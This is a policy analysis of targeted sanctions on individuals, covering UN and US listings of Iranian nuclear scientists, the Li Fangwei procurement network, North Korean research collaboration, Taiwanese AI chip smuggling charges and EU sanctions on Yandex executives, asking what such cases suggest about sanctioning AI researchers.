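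Every state had to freeze these people's assets, but they could still travel. A government that let Qannadi into the country, or through one of its airports, only had to notify a committee of the Council. According to the United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5647th Meeting* (2007), resolution 1747 extended the freeze and the notification rule in March 2007 to more people. They included Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, two senior scientists at the defence ministry.

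The first travel ban came a year later. Resolution 1803, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran’s Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008), required states to refuse entry to five people, Qannadi and four managers of nuclear sites at Natanz, Arak and Esfahan. States could still admit their own nationals, and the committee could allow travel for humanitarian or religious reasons. The resolution also applied the notification rule to 13 more people.

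All five held posts in Iran's declared nuclear programme. They did not include Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani, whom Western governments suspected of weapons work, so for two more years any country could lawfully admit those two if it told the committee. Resolution 1929 ended that in June 2010. A trade-law blog, *UN Security Council enacts resolution* (2010), counted 35 people who moved from travel "vigilance" to a full ban.

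| Resolution | Date | People added | Travel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737 | December 2006 | 12 | States report their travel |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15 | States report their travel |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 13 | Ban for five people already listed; states report the others' travel |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 1 | Ban for everyone listed |

The committee later added two members of the Revolutionary Guards, bringing the total to 43. All 43 are on the sanctions list of the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, SECO (2026). Judging by the list's job descriptions, 23 worked in nuclear research, enrichment, fuel production or uranium mining, and most of the others were military officers or missile officials. Some of the 23 were fairly junior. Haleh Bakhtiar is listed for "involvement in the production of magnesium at a concentration of 99.9%".

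UN measures also take effect only when governments write them into local law. Hong Kong did so for the first two resolutions in September 2007, nine months after the first, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

The stated aims of Resolution 1737 were to persuade Iran to comply and to constrain its nuclear and missile programmes. The Council did not ask the listed scientists to do anything. It promised to end the asset freezes once Iran had met the Council's demands. It could also remove an individual name, but the resolution sets no criteria for doing so, and Qannadi would not have gained a right to removal by resigning.

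### The "two paths" statement

The United States also listed Iranian scientists under its own 2005 executive order against people who spread weapons of mass destruction. It listed Fakhrizadeh in July 2008. In August 2014 it listed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, its Persian acronym), which he had founded three years earlier. The State Department describes SPND as the successor to the Amad plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme before 2004.

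After the 2015 nuclear deal, the United States made no new listings aimed specifically at nuclear work until 22 March 2019, after President Trump had left the deal (Ben Taleblu, 2019, *U.S. increases pressure on Iran with slate of nuclear sanctions*). The new listings covered 14 people and 17 entities linked to SPND. Stone (2019), in *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute*, reported that the names seemed to come from the nuclear archive that Israel had taken from Iran the year before. The 14 people included group heads, but also an explosives expert, a specialist in calculations and measurement, and a commercial manager who handled customs paperwork.

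The State Department told Iran's "next generation of scientists" that they could do "noble work" away from weapons of mass destruction, or work for proliferation organisations and risk sanctions. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program* reproduces the announcement.

At a press briefing that day, two unnamed officials' message to anyone considering a job at SPND was "Don't do this", according to the transcript, the US State Department's *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019). One official hoped to make it hard for SPND to recruit a new generation of weapons scientists. The other said that sanctions would restrict listed people's chances to travel, attend conferences and do research at foreign universities, and that this was "especially relevant to young professionals".

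Reporters asked twice what the 14 newly listed people could do to get off the list, and the official who answered did not name any steps. The official first said there would be "a very, very high bar" and declined to say more. When asked again, the official said that foreign institutions should stop working with the 14 and that employees the government had not yet named "need to get out of the program", and also mentioned scientists who had not joined SPND.

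The theory is reasonable, within limits. A physics graduate in Tehran might hope to spend a few years at a European university. SPND offers her a salary and good equipment, but taking the job might prevent her from going. The threat will influence her if she believes it, has a realistic chance of working abroad, and can find a civilian job instead. The US government did not offer to help Iranian scientists find civilian work, whereas in the 1990s it had paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

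She would also have to know which employers to avoid, since a graduate who took a job in medical materials might believe she had chosen the noble path while working for an SPND front. The SPND front and cover companies listed in 2019 included Paradise Medical Pioneers, which makes composites and polymers, and a firm that imports radioisotopes with legitimate medical uses. SPND's research groups worked on lasers, DNA sequencing and cognitive science. One official admitted at the briefing that much of the work had civilian uses, which he called "the cover".

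An employee already in the programme could reasonably have concluded from the 2019 list that resigning might not protect him. The Treasury described Akbar Motallebizadeh as a former head of one SPND group, and Jalal Emami Gharah Hajjlu as someone who "was" a weapons researcher there, but it did not say whether either man had left the wider programme.

### The listings of 2020 and 2025

In March 2020 the Commerce Department added five more scientists to the Entity List. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Oil Smugglers, Nuclear Program* (2020) describes their roles in the Amad plan. One led the project to fit a probable nuclear device into a missile's re-entry vehicle, and another supervised work on testing nuclear explosives. The State Department said that all five still worked for the Iranian state, and it repeated the "two paths" warning in slightly milder words. The new warning cited "financial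 and reputational risk", but the risk was mostly reputational because the Entity List only controls exports.

The US State Department sanctioned three officials and one entity over nuclear-related research in May 2025, and five more people and a company connected to SPND on 1 October. The second group included SPND's director, its head of research and Ali Bakouei, who runs the department of atomic and molecular physics at Tarbiat Modares University (US State Department, *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions*, 2025). The October sanctions were part of a larger action against 44 people and entities.

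The UN sanctions had returned four days earlier, on 27 September 2025. Under the 2015 deal, they would come back automatically if a party reported serious violations by Iran and the Security Council did not vote within 30 days to keep them lifted. *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2026), published in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, records that the notification came on 28 August and that no such vote succeeded. Iran, Russia and China maintain that the return was legally void, so a listed scientist's travel ban may apply in France but not in Russia.

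DamavandTec, the company that the State Department listed in October, had arranged for Iranian nuclear experts to travel to Russia in search of sensitive technology and expertise, according to the fact sheet. If that is correct, years of American listings had not cut the programme's scientists off from foreign colleagues, though the listings may have narrowed their choice of countries.

### What the listed scientists did next

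Fakhrizadeh's career is the best documented. The UN listed him in March 2007 and the United States in July 2008. He then founded SPND in February 2011 and ran it until assassins killed him in November 2020. Sanctions did not remove him from weapons-related research at any point in those 13 years.

Abbasi-Davani's career advanced even further. He had been under a UN asset freeze since 2007 and a travel ban since 2010 when he became head of the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran in early 2011. He held the post until 2013.

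Other officials also held senior defence posts after they were listed. Ahmad Vahid Dastjerdi, a missile official listed in 2006, was deputy defence minister in 2009 and 2010. Mohammad Eslami, who ran a defence research institute when the Council listed him in 2008, was deputy defence minister from 2012 to 2013. Reza Mozaffarinia, whom the US Treasury listed in May 2013 for his work for the defence ministry, was director of SPND by October 2025, and the State Department then listed him again.

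These careers are good evidence that being listed did not damage a senior official's prospects inside Iran. They are weaker evidence about scientists in general, because scientists who depart quietly, unlike those promoted to public office, leave no record. The Swiss list still gives Qannadi's job as vice-president for research, the post he held in 2006, although he is now 73. If one of the centrifuge engineers had moved to the car industry in 2009, that engineer's entry would probably be unchanged.

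One small clue is the diplomatic passport that Iran issued to Hamid-Reza Mohajerani in June 2014, while he was under the UN travel ban. The Council had listed him in March 2008, when he was 30, for managing production at a uranium conversion plant. He may never have used the passport, but he evidently still had his government's confidence.

As their employer, the Iranian state also had far more influence over these scientists than any foreign government did. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, work on the Amad plan stopped because Iran's leaders ordered a halt in late 2003, three years before the first UN listing. The halt was probably the largest change in what Iran's weapons scientists did. When the agency later asked to interview Fakhrizadeh about his earlier work, Iran refused.

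Being sanctioned closed few options for Fakhrizadeh. He had senior rank and generous state funding, presumably had no plans to work in Europe, and probably knew too much for Iran to let him leave anyway. The listing could therefore hardly have driven him out of the programme or trapped him in it. His career is weak evidence of how an AI researcher with offers from three countries would respond, because she would have many more options to lose.

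### The recruits who may have stayed away

The US government mainly wanted its sanctions to influence graduates in Tehran who were not on any sanctions list. A graduate who turned down a job at SPND might have done so because of the sanctions, or because of the pay, her politics, her parents or a place at a university in Canada. She would have had good reason not to explain her decision publicly.

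The officials at the 2019 briefing did not claim to know whether sanctions had changed what the scientists did. One said "we hope" that the sanctions would make it harder for Iran to attract talent. SPND had been under sanctions for more than four years by then, long enough for any effect on hiring to show, but the officials gave no figures on vacancies or applicants. The State Department said only that SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people.

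If SPND had about 1,500 staff, the 14 people listed in 2019 were equal to about 1% of them, and several of the 14 worked at front companies or had left their posts. A junior researcher could reasonably have thought she was unlikely to be listed. But the officials wanted to make any association with SPND "radioactive". A European professor who had read the announcement might reject an applicant with SPND on her CV even if she had not been listed. This informal penalty could affect many more people than the listings did, and could deter even those who didn't expect to be listed.

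The 2025 appointments do not show whether sanctions hurt SPND's recruitment. The State Department described Mohammad Reza Ghadir Zare Zaghalchi, the new head of a group that works on radiation detection, as a "longtime" SPND official, and the director had been in the defence establishment since at least 2013. SPND may have relied on ageing staff because younger scientists would not join, but most organisations promote experienced people to senior posts.

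It may be possible to get better evidence. The names of the people listed in 2019 are public, and many worked in fields where researchers publish. To test whether the sanctions isolated them, one could compare how often they and unlisted Iranians in the same fields appeared at conferences and published with foreign co-authors, before and after March 2019. Studying recruitment would require data on where the graduates of a few physics and engineering departments went to work, and whether that changed after 2014 or 2019.

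Sanctions may also have helped SPND keep its staff. One of the officials described SPND as Iran's way to "keep the gang together", employing its weapons scientists so that their skills stayed sharp. If that was Tehran's aim, listing those scientists may have served it by closing off jobs abroad. The threat of being listed could still have discouraged recruits, but the available evidence does not show how large either effect was.

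### Separating sanctions from assassinations and air strikes

These scientists faced physical attacks as well as sanctions. Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. A bomb wounded Abbasi-Davani in November 2010, a few months before he took over Iran's atomic agency. Israeli air strikes killed him and several of his colleagues in June 2025.

The assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists make the effect of sanctions very hard to isolate. A graduate who rejected SPND in 2012 could have feared being killed as well as losing a visa. If records showed that recruitment fell after 2010, the travel ban and the killings would both be plausible explanations, though the killings would seem the stronger one. The effect is easier to isolate between December 2006 and the end of 2009, when the UN listings had begun but the main series of assassinations had not. But most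 of those listed in that period faced only an asset freeze and travel notification, and the US government had not yet made its appeal to young scientists.

The deaths also should not count as successes for sanctions. Fakhrizadeh stopped running SPND because he died. Switzerland added him to its sanctions list almost five years later, in October 2025, when it restored the UN's old names. SPND still had leaders after the killings, and by October 2025 the State Department had listed its director and head of research.

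A scientist who faces both sanctions and assassination may not separate the two dangers. A government that publishes a weapons scientist's name, birth date and employer intends to embarrass him and warn his bank, but he may worry more that the details will help someone kill him. An AI researcher without that fear would probably find the same announcement less frightening, so even clear evidence of deterrence in Iran might overstate what sanctions alone could do.

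### Bans on teaching Iranian students

Resolution 1737 also contained a measure that applied to people whether or not they were involved in the nuclear programme. Paragraph 17 called on states to prevent specialised teaching or training of "Iranian nationals" in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or to missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. The restriction covered a class of people, defined by their nationality and the subject they wanted to study.

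The Netherlands applied it strictly, barring Iranians from 2008 from certain courses involving nuclear technology unless the education minister granted an exemption. The University of Twente for a time turned away all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

An undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor, all Dutch-Iranian dual nationals, sued the Dutch state. They won in The Hague's district court in February 2010 and on appeal in April 2011, according to a parliamentary paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. The Supreme Court also ruled for them on 14 December 2012. The government had argued that it could not carry out the resolution without treating Iranians differently. The court was not convinced, because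 other countries had carried it out without such differential treatment.

The government responded by extending the rule to students and researchers of every nationality. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013) required them to get an exemption to study certain subjects. It left out bachelor's degrees and listed only six areas in higher education, all at Delft University of Technology, including reactor physics, re-entry technology and a student rocket project. The minister had to grant the exemption unless the risk of the knowledge reaching Iran's programme was unacceptably high.

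Under the 2015 deal, the EU suspended the ban on sharing knowledge. The ban returned with the UN sanctions, and the Dutch government published new rules in March 2026. These again apply to all nationalities, but they cover a far broader list of 14 subjects, including advanced physics, advanced electrical engineering, and advanced computer simulation "and related computer sciences". Officials may use personal data to check whether an applicant has a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. Almost every Iranian applicant will have one, so the minister may end up refusing much the same people as before 2012, although each applicant now gets an individual decision.

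Teaching bans fit badly with the "two paths" statement. The State Department promised young Iranians that they could avoid sanctions by staying out of weapons work. Under the original Dutch rule, a student who had never considered working for SPND needed the same exemption as one who had already accepted a job there. Avoiding the programme did not make it easier for her to study in Delft, and she may have had fewer places to study than before. A foreign degree is one of the main ways a scientist from a closed country finds a career elsewhere, so a ban that keeps useful knowledge from a weapons programme can also keep in Iran the people most likely to leave.

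The 2013 version did less of this damage because it was narrow. An Iranian could study almost anything at a Dutch university without asking the minister, and the restrictions covered the few laboratories where the knowledge was most dangerous. The 2026 list is much less precise.

### North Korean scientists and their foreign co-authors

North Korea's scientists have less freedom than Iran's to choose their work or leave the country, so a threat to sanction them is unlikely to change their careers. Sanctions could still cut them off from foreign colleagues. For *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California assembled a dataset of publications that North Korean scientists wrote with foreign co-authors between 1958 and April 2018, which gives an indication of how much contact they had. The center also looked for research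 with possible military uses.

A study found 1,304 papers that North Korean scientists had written with foreign co-authors. At least 100 of them, or about 8%, dealt with identifiably dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Scientific Collaboration May Help North Korea Evade Sanctions*. Chinese scientists had co-authored 913 of the papers, about 70%, and Germans were a distant second, according to AsiaNews' *Chinese and German scientists helping Pyongyang’s 'dual-use' nuclear technology* (2018). If Western universities had ended all their joint research with North Korea, most of the collaboration would not have been affected.

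The totals do not measure the effect of sanctions. They cover 60 years, most of them before the UN imposed any nuclear sanctions on North Korea, and they include scientists whom no government had listed. They also miss whatever the scientists chose not to publish, which presumably includes the most sensitive work. A similar count for AI would have the further problem that the field has no agreed definition. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched for technical terms instead of possible uses, which gives a more consistent count but does not show what the research is for.

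The figure of 100 dual-use papers also depends on judgement. The German broadcaster DW examined nine papers that Herrmann, a laser physicist at a German institute, published with North Korean colleagues between 2017 and 2020. All were basic research and openly available. DW asked six independent physicists about Herrmann's most recent paper with Im, his main North Korean co-author. Three considered it harmless and three saw potential for military use. If specialists divide evenly over one paper, a researcher choosing a project cannot be sure whether it will be judged dual-use.

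A foreign co-author is a much more promising target for deterrence than a scientist in Pyongyang. Im may have had little say in whether to work on lasers, while Herrmann could have stopped whenever he liked and had a European career to lose. The MacArthur Foundation notes that such joint research may already count as banned technical assistance, though an outright ban would have humanitarian costs.

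## Did sanctions on procurement agents stop the trade?

Sanctions should hurt procurement agents much more than the Iranian nuclear scientists they buy for. A scientist can work for decades without a foreign bank account, but an agent needs one to collect money from Tehran, pay suppliers and book freight. US measures cost the best-documented agent, a Chinese metals trader called Li Fangwei, millions of dollars, but he still supplied Iran's missile programme for years after the United States listed him. When he disappeared in 2019, probably into a Chinese prison, an associate allegedly continued the trade.

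### How a procurement agent works

Suppose that a military university in Tehran wants an accelerometer, a sensor that helps to guide missiles. Export rules forbid the manufacturer to sell it to such a customer. A procurement agent can get it anyway in about five steps:

1. The university sends the agent an order.
2. The agent sets up or borrows a front company, often in Hong Kong or mainland China, and orders the accelerometer in that company's name.
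3. The agent gives the seller a false end user, such as a civilian laboratory, and signs a certificate to that effect if the seller wants one.
4. The university pays the front company through intermediaries, and the front company pays the seller.
5. A freight company delivers the accelerometer to the front company, which sends it on to Iran.

If OFAC lists the agent, the university will not care, and the false certificate need not mention the agent. The listing matters when someone outside the network checks a name, mostly at the second, fourth and fifth steps. A manufacturer may refuse the order, an American bank must block the payment, and a foreign bank or shipper may turn the agent away for fear of secondary sanctions. All of them have to recognise the agent first. OFAC's 50% rule also blocks any company the agent owns, but a bank clerk in New York who sees a payment to "Blue Sky Industry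 Corporation" cannot easily tell that it belongs to Li Fangwei.

### Li Fangwei's first front companies

Li, who also called himself Karl Lee, ran LIMMT Economic and Trade Company in the Chinese port of Dalian. According to *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024), a review of a book about Li by four German journalists, he had his father set up the original company in 1998. LIMMT sold ordinary metals around the world and missile materials to Iran. *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* (Arnold and Salisbury, 2023) ranks his activities second in scale only to those of A.Q. Khan, who sold nuclear enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

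The State Department sanctioned LIMMT in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014), and the Treasury added the company to the SDN List in June 2006. The listing thwarted numerous payments. Li then created front companies and told customers to pay those instead, because otherwise "the money can be blocked as of last time!!!" He told another customer to assure American banks that one of the new companies had nothing to do with LIMMT. The Treasury's *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases* reports these messages and also describes confused customers and operational difficulties. The messages are good evidence both that the sanctions caused Li trouble and that he found a way round them.

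The Treasury listed Li personally on 7 April 2009, along with eight aliases of his companies. The same day, Manhattan's district attorney announced a 118-count indictment. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Indictment of a Chinese Citizen and his Company for Violation of Sanctions* (2009) alleges that LIMMT sent and received dozens of payments through American banks under false names between November 2006 and September 2008. Its shipments to Iran's military included 15,000 kilograms of an aluminium alloy used almost exclusively in long-range missiles, and 24,500 kilograms of maraging steel, which is suitable for both centrifuges and missiles.

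LIMMT's ordinary customers paid mainly in dollars, whereas Iran's military paid mainly in euros. Losing access to American banks therefore threatened Li's legitimate business more directly than his missile business. That could have made him an ideal target for coercion, since he could have dropped Iran to save his legitimate business. But front companies let him keep both, although they confused some customers.

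### The 2014 "blitz" and its results

The personal listing did not end the trade either. In 2011 Li reportedly agreed to supply 1,500 gyroscopes and accelerometers, enough for about 500 missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Li Fang Wei*. A senior State Department official said that he was still supplying Iran in March 2014. The department imposed further sanctions on him in February 2013, December 2014 and September 2015. Among other things, these barred him from US government contracts and assistance, a restriction that probably had little effect on him.

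American officials tried much harder in April 2014. Federal prosecutors charged Li with using front companies for more than 165 transactions in US dollars since 2006, worth about $8.5 million in total. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. OFAC listed eight more front companies, although the King's College researchers thought, based on Chinese databases, that the eight names belonged to only four companies. The Commerce Department put nine of Li's suppliers on the Entity List.

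The most damaging measure was probably the seizure of $6,895,000, a figure announced by the US Justice Department. Li's money was in Chinese banks, beyond the direct reach of an American court, but those banks kept dollar accounts at banks in the United States. US law let prosecutors seize funds from these correspondent accounts in place of Li's money. *The great takedown* (2014), by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College, put his prohibited sales to Iran at more than $10 million in all, so the seizure was a heavy loss.

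The seizure required warrants and also depended on the earlier listings, which had made Li's disguised dollar payments illegal. Export Law Blog asked at the time whether a prosecution was also useful. The indictment did at least make foreign travel riskier for Li.

Li's business was under strain in the following years. In 2015 and 2016 his companies sued Chinese firms that had tried to back out of sales to them, in some cases over proliferation concerns or after export control officials had intervened. Some Chinese suppliers had evidently become unwilling to deal with him. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) reports that his network also demanded compensation for lost profits, and suggests that it was trying to recoup its losses. In September 2018 local authorities ordered his graphite factory to stop work, citing pollution.

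But Li was still in business. The factory belonged to Sinotech Dalian, a company that he and his younger brother had founded in June 2006, the same month the Treasury listed LIMMT. The United States did not list Sinotech until April 2014, and the factory remained on the online marketplace Alibaba until that November. Liu concluded in 2018 that Li was almost certainly active in Dalian and that his network was in its fourth version. Its companies had new officers and owners on paper, and one shareholder was a dead woman who was probably Li's mother. The core members, the companies' Chinese names and the physical assets had not changed.

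### Li's disappearance

China took no visible action against Li for most of this time. When the United States charged him in 2014, Beijing said that it "resolutely opposes" unilateral American sanctions on Chinese companies or individuals (Reuters, 2014). In 2019 he apparently went to prison in China, though no government has confirmed it. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) sets out the circumstantial evidence. A neighbour told undercover journalists that Li was in jail. His older brother could not reach him, and American officials who had been vocal about him fell silent.

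Arnold and Salisbury think a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing was the likely cause of Li's imprisonment. They conclude that American enforcement made his life difficult and left him substantially poorer, but did not put him in prison. The pressure may have helped indirectly by making him important enough to bargain over, but that took 15 years of sanctions, charges and publicity.

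His removal may not have ended the business. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of Sinotech, of helping to supply Iran with isostatic graphite from March 2019 to September 2022. This dense material is used in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of re-entry vehicles. Qiao allegedly opened a bank account for a new front company, Lexing International Trade, and wired it $6,255 in 2020 and $8,840 in 2021 from an account in New York, according to *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024).

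It is less clear how much of the business survived. When the journalists visited the factory in August 2021, they found an open gate, rusted machinery and no people. Krzyzaniak nevertheless thinks it was active. The company was still registered in 2023 with at least eight employees, a satellite image from October 2021 shows a truck by the warehouse, and Li's younger brother reportedly said the factory was running. The charges against Qiao support this view, though he has not been convicted and the two transfers are tiny compared with the millions Li once moved. The network probably survived Li's departure, perhaps on a much smaller scale.

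### How networks adapt

Li's methods are common. From 2007 until at least 2020, a network led by Baoxia Liu sent American electronics to Iran for missiles and drones, using several Chinese front companies interchangeably, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). Hong Kong firms known as company secretaries legally establish such companies and give them an address, which makes them look credible to American suppliers, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*. One family of company secretaries has long supported Liu's network.

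A front company is therefore easy to replace, but the people behind it tend to stay. WireScreen's *Separate Sanctions, Corporate Connections* (2026) used ownership records, staff, addresses, telephone numbers and email domains to connect firms that OFAC sanctioned in 2026 with Chinese companies associated with a separate action three years earlier. WireScreen sells corporate data, so it has an interest in showing that such tracing works, but Liu's study of the Li network found the same continuity. This continuity is the best argument for listing individuals. An owner whose company is listed can open another, but if OFAC lists the owner too, banks can look for that name behind every later company. Iran Watch's *The Cat's Out of the Bag* recommends targeting the owners and affiliates of evasive companies for a similar reason.

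To enforce sanctions, banks and suppliers must recognize the sanctioned party. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Supply Chain Ecosystem Behind Iran's Drone Campaign* reports that small firms registered for unrelated civilian trades have supplied precision aircraft parts to Iran's drone makers, and that ordinary risk screening has difficulty detecting them. One company that supposedly sold e-cigarettes and chewing gum exported thousands of aerospace components. The article calls sanctions "impotent" against such evasion, but that goes too far, given Li's blocked payments and lost millions.

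The trade as a whole has continued. China sent Iran's defence ministry about 1,300 air shipments containing dual-use drone and missile components in the first half of 2026, according to Iranian customs data cited in The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. Iran's demand was unusually high because it was at war for part of that time. Nobody can observe how large the trade would have been without sanctions, and case studies miss any traders who quietly stopped selling to Iranian customers after reading about LIMMT in 2006.

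Arnold and Salisbury find in *Going it Alone* that American enforcement abroad can disrupt networks in other countries but makes those countries less inclined to carry out their own duties under Resolution 1540, the UN measure on controlling weapons-related trade. Their enforcement matters because local police can arrest a broker whom OFAC can only put on a sanctions list.

### Listing the whole network

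When procurement networks adapt to sanctions, one response is to list everyone involved at once. On 24 August 2026 the Treasury listed five people and 17 companies that it linked to procurement for Iran's defence ministry, part of a much larger action described in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong company at the centre of the network, had helped obtain laser optics and other equipment for a military university. The Treasury listed Tian Jianbai, who had coordinated the purchase of an accelerometer, and Zhang Limei, a contact for billing and deliveries. It also listed companies that had transferred money to the network, and an Iranian freight firm that had handled shipments to SPND, along with the firm's partners in China and Hong Kong.

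Listing the network's buyers, payment companies and shippers together is more disruptive than listing Sweet Ocean alone, because the network has to replace them all at once. On the same day, the State Department listed Seyyed Mahdi Farahi, the deputy defence minister who directs Iran's arms procurement, according to its *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast with Sanctions Targeting Iran's Military Activities* (2026). But Farahi is the customer, and he can keep placing orders without a foreign bank account.

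OFAC also listed several groups of weapons buyers in 2026. After rounds on 8 May and 10 June, it sanctioned four people and three companies that it linked to purchases for the Revolutionary Guards. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime* identifies the people as Behrouz Namazi, who runs an aircraft-parts company in Tehran; Mariya Selina, head of finance at a Moscow aviation firm; a colleague of hers who arranged travel; and Dounia Ettaib, an Italian in Milan. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for them risk secondary sanctions. Ettaib may well suffer most, since European banks have dropped sanctioned customers they could legally have kept. Namazi has much less to lose because he already lives under the sanctions on Iran.

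North Korea's IT worker schemes use facilitators to hide a seller instead of a buyer. North Korean programmers take remote jobs with American companies under false identities and earn foreign currency for their government. In October 2026, OFAC sanctioned ten people and one entity for their roles in such schemes, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. A facilitator who helps a programmer pass an employer's checks or collect a salary depends on companies and banks that screen names. The programmer is a poor target for a listing, because the employer does not know his real name and he probably has no American savings or travel plans that a listing could affect.

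### Why brokers and scientists respond differently

A sanctions listing targets the access to foreign suppliers, banks and shippers that a broker sells. Brokers are usually in the business for money, so added costs might persuade them to leave it. But if one leaves, another trader can take the order, perhaps at a higher price, and the weapons programme may only be delayed. Sanctioning brokers therefore usually makes procurement more expensive for the programme without stopping it.

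Sanctions have the most effect on the people a programme can most easily spare. A listing could do little to a scientist such as Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, because the Iranian state supported him. But if he had left, the programme would have lost years of experience that a company secretary in Hong Kong could not supply.

The difference between brokers and researchers is one of degree. Li owned a large graphite factory and reportedly worked through the Iranian embassy in Beijing, so he was much harder to replace than the nominal director of a shell company. That may be why American officials pursued him for so long. A listing can also trap a broker, as it might a researcher. If a metals trader loses his legitimate customers, he may have only those in Tehran left.

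### Smugglers of AI chips

AI chip smugglers are procurement agents, and their methods are similar to those of other agents. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges against nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, over servers containing advanced Nvidia chips that went to China. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026), the defendants allegedly claimed that 130 servers were for a rented facility in Taiwan, which did not have enough rack space or power for them.

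That false end user would have been fairly easy to check. A seller can hardly verify where a part as small as an accelerometer ends up, but 130 AI servers need a building with a large electricity supply. Buying them also takes far more money than Qiao's graphite payments did, and such sums are harder to pass through an obscure company's account. A listing might therefore obstruct a chip broker more than it did Li, provided that manufacturers and banks check who is behind the company placing the order. But the profits are also larger and would attract new brokers to replace those listed.

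Arrest is the better measure against insiders like the three employees in Taiwan. It removes them from the company whose checks they could help a buyer evade, and it may give investigators their phones, records and testimony. A listing would add little, because an employer would presumably dismiss them anyway. A listing may be the only measure available against a buyer in Shenzhen. Arnold and Salisbury point out that Li was supplying Iran, not China, and doubt that Beijing would give up an agent working in China's national interest. A broker who obtains chips for Chinese laboratories is therefore unlikely to end up in a Chinese prison, as Li apparently did.

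The order of indictment and sanctions also matters. American investigators sometimes lure suspects to friendly countries that will arrest and extradite them, but a suspect who sees his name on a published sanctions list knows to stay at home. Li was careful about travel, and by 2009 he had good reason to be. If a chip broker still takes holidays in Thailand, prosecutors would do better to indict him under seal and ask OFAC to delay listing him.

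## What happened when technology founders and engineers were targeted?

The founders and engineers of private technology companies resemble AI researchers more closely than weapons scientists or metals traders do. They are well paid, many have lived in several countries, and other companies would hire them. Western governments have targeted such people in at least four cases since 2022. The EU sanctioned two leaders of the Russian internet company Yandex. The United States sanctioned the people behind a spyware business and a developer of cryptocurrency software. It also barred Americans from helping China make advanced chips.

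Several of the people listed gave up their posts or cut their ties with the business. Yandex's founder went furthest. He condemned Russia's war and left his Russian business, but he had already lived abroad for eight years when the EU listed him. The chip rule did not name individuals, but it probably made more engineers stop work than all the listings did. They knew in advance what the rule required, and they could comply by resigning.

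### Yandex's executives

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU imposed an asset freeze and a travel ban on Tigran Khudaverdyan, executive director and deputy chief executive of Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine. He was 40 and an Armenian national born in Yerevan.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/427* (2022) gives the reasons for sanctioning Khudaverdyan. Yandex's former head of news had accused the company of being a "key element in hiding information" about the war, and its search engine was warning users who looked for news about Ukraine of unreliable information on the internet. Khudaverdyan had also attended a meeting with President Putin at the Kremlin on the day of the invasion to discuss the effect of Western sanctions. The Council took his invitation as proof that he belonged to Putin's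 inner circle and supported policies that threatened Ukraine.

The regulation uses almost the same words about the Kremlin meeting for a fertiliser executive, the head of the electricity grid operator and the president of a business lobby. It does not say that Khudaverdyan ordered the search warnings, and it notes that the warnings followed government threats against the media. He could change what he did at Yandex but not the fact that he had attended the meeting.

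He resigned that month. In June he sued the Council over what he called "discriminatory and disproportionate" sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Yandex Head Takes EU to Court Over Sanctions* (2022). Lursoft's sanctions database entry, *Tigran Oganesovich Khudaverdyan*, still showed him on the EU list in August 2025. In its later reasons for the listing, reproduced by OpenSanctions, the EU acknowledges that he resigned because of it but maintains that he "remains among the top managers of Yandex". If that is true, he lost his title but little of his influence; if not, he gave up his role, as the EU presumably wanted, and stayed under sanctions anyway.

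In June 2022 the EU next sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's founder and chief executive. It accused the company of promoting state media in its search results and demoting material critical of the Kremlin. Volozh immediately resigned as chief executive and left the board. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Yandex CEO Arkady Volozh resigns after EU sanctions* (2022) reports that his family trust held 45.3% of the voting shares in Yandex's Dutch parent company but 8.6% of its economic value, and that he handed his voting power to the board while the sanctions lasted. He called the EU's decision "misguided and ultimately counterproductive".

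Arkady Volozh's resignation is weak evidence that sanctions changed his mind, because EU asset freezes can extend to companies that a listed person controls. As a founder with 45% of the votes, he had to step back to protect Yandex whatever he thought of the war.

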